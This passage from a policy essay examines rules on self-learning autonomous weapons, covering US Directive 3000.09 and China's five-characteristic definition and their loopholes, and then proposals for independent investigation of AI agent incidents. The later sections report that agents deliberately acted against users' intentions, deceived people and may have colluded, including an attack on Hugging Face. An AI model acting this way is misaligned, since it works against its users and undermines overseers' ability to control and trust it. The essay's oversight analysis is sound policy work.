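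The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon changes after its operational tests, the armed forces must test it again to check that its safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service interprets this requirement as covering changes that result from machine learning.

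If applied strictly, the directive would make constant learning in the field almost impossible, because every new behaviour would need a test. But somebody has to detect the new behaviour first, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review of a new weapon in cases of urgent military need. Competition would make a waiver most tempting when the weapon is likely to be used most. The directive applies to a "weapon system", which the American military uses to mean one or more weapons together with their equipment. An army that bought a swarm as one product might therefore test it as a whole, but the directive does not limit the damage that thousands of separately approved weapons could do together.

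China included learning in its definition of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 position paper for talks at the United Nations. The paper listed five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, no way of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and "evolution". "Evolution" means that the device learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these five characteristics "unacceptable".

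Of the four texts, only China's treats unexpected learning as a reason to reject a machine altogether. It is also the weakest, because neither paper is law and China appears to require all five characteristics at once. An army could therefore develop a weapon that drifts badly, give it an off switch and stay outside the definition. The definition also refers to a single device, and by "evolution" it means learning by that device rather than selection among many. If a hundred drones learned from a shared memory, each might fall outside the definition even if the group had become impossible to stop.

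### METR's call for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that outside researchers should lead investigations into serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from the main developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would establish which models took part, how their reasoning changed and whether they deceived people or colluded with one another. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's fixes would remove it.

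The researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR admits that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial inquiries to give the public the basic facts. The researchers at OpenAI in August had much less access than the full proposal calls for.

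When a population of agents drifts, it is useful to ask about collusion as well as test single models. An investigator would also need the agents' memories and tools as they were at the time, and a record of which agents had been in contact. Few companies would keep all this without a reason.

Companies still control what outsiders may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. For METR's November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The November terms are better for readers, who cannot learn anything from a suppressed review.

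According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose taking the choice away from the companies by creating a federal agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence. The agency would start each investigation in response to clear triggers and could bring in outside experts such as METR. This would suit a sudden attack much better than slow drift, which may do no visible damage for a year. To find drift earlier, the agency would also need the power to test systems against their original baselines when nothing seems wrong.
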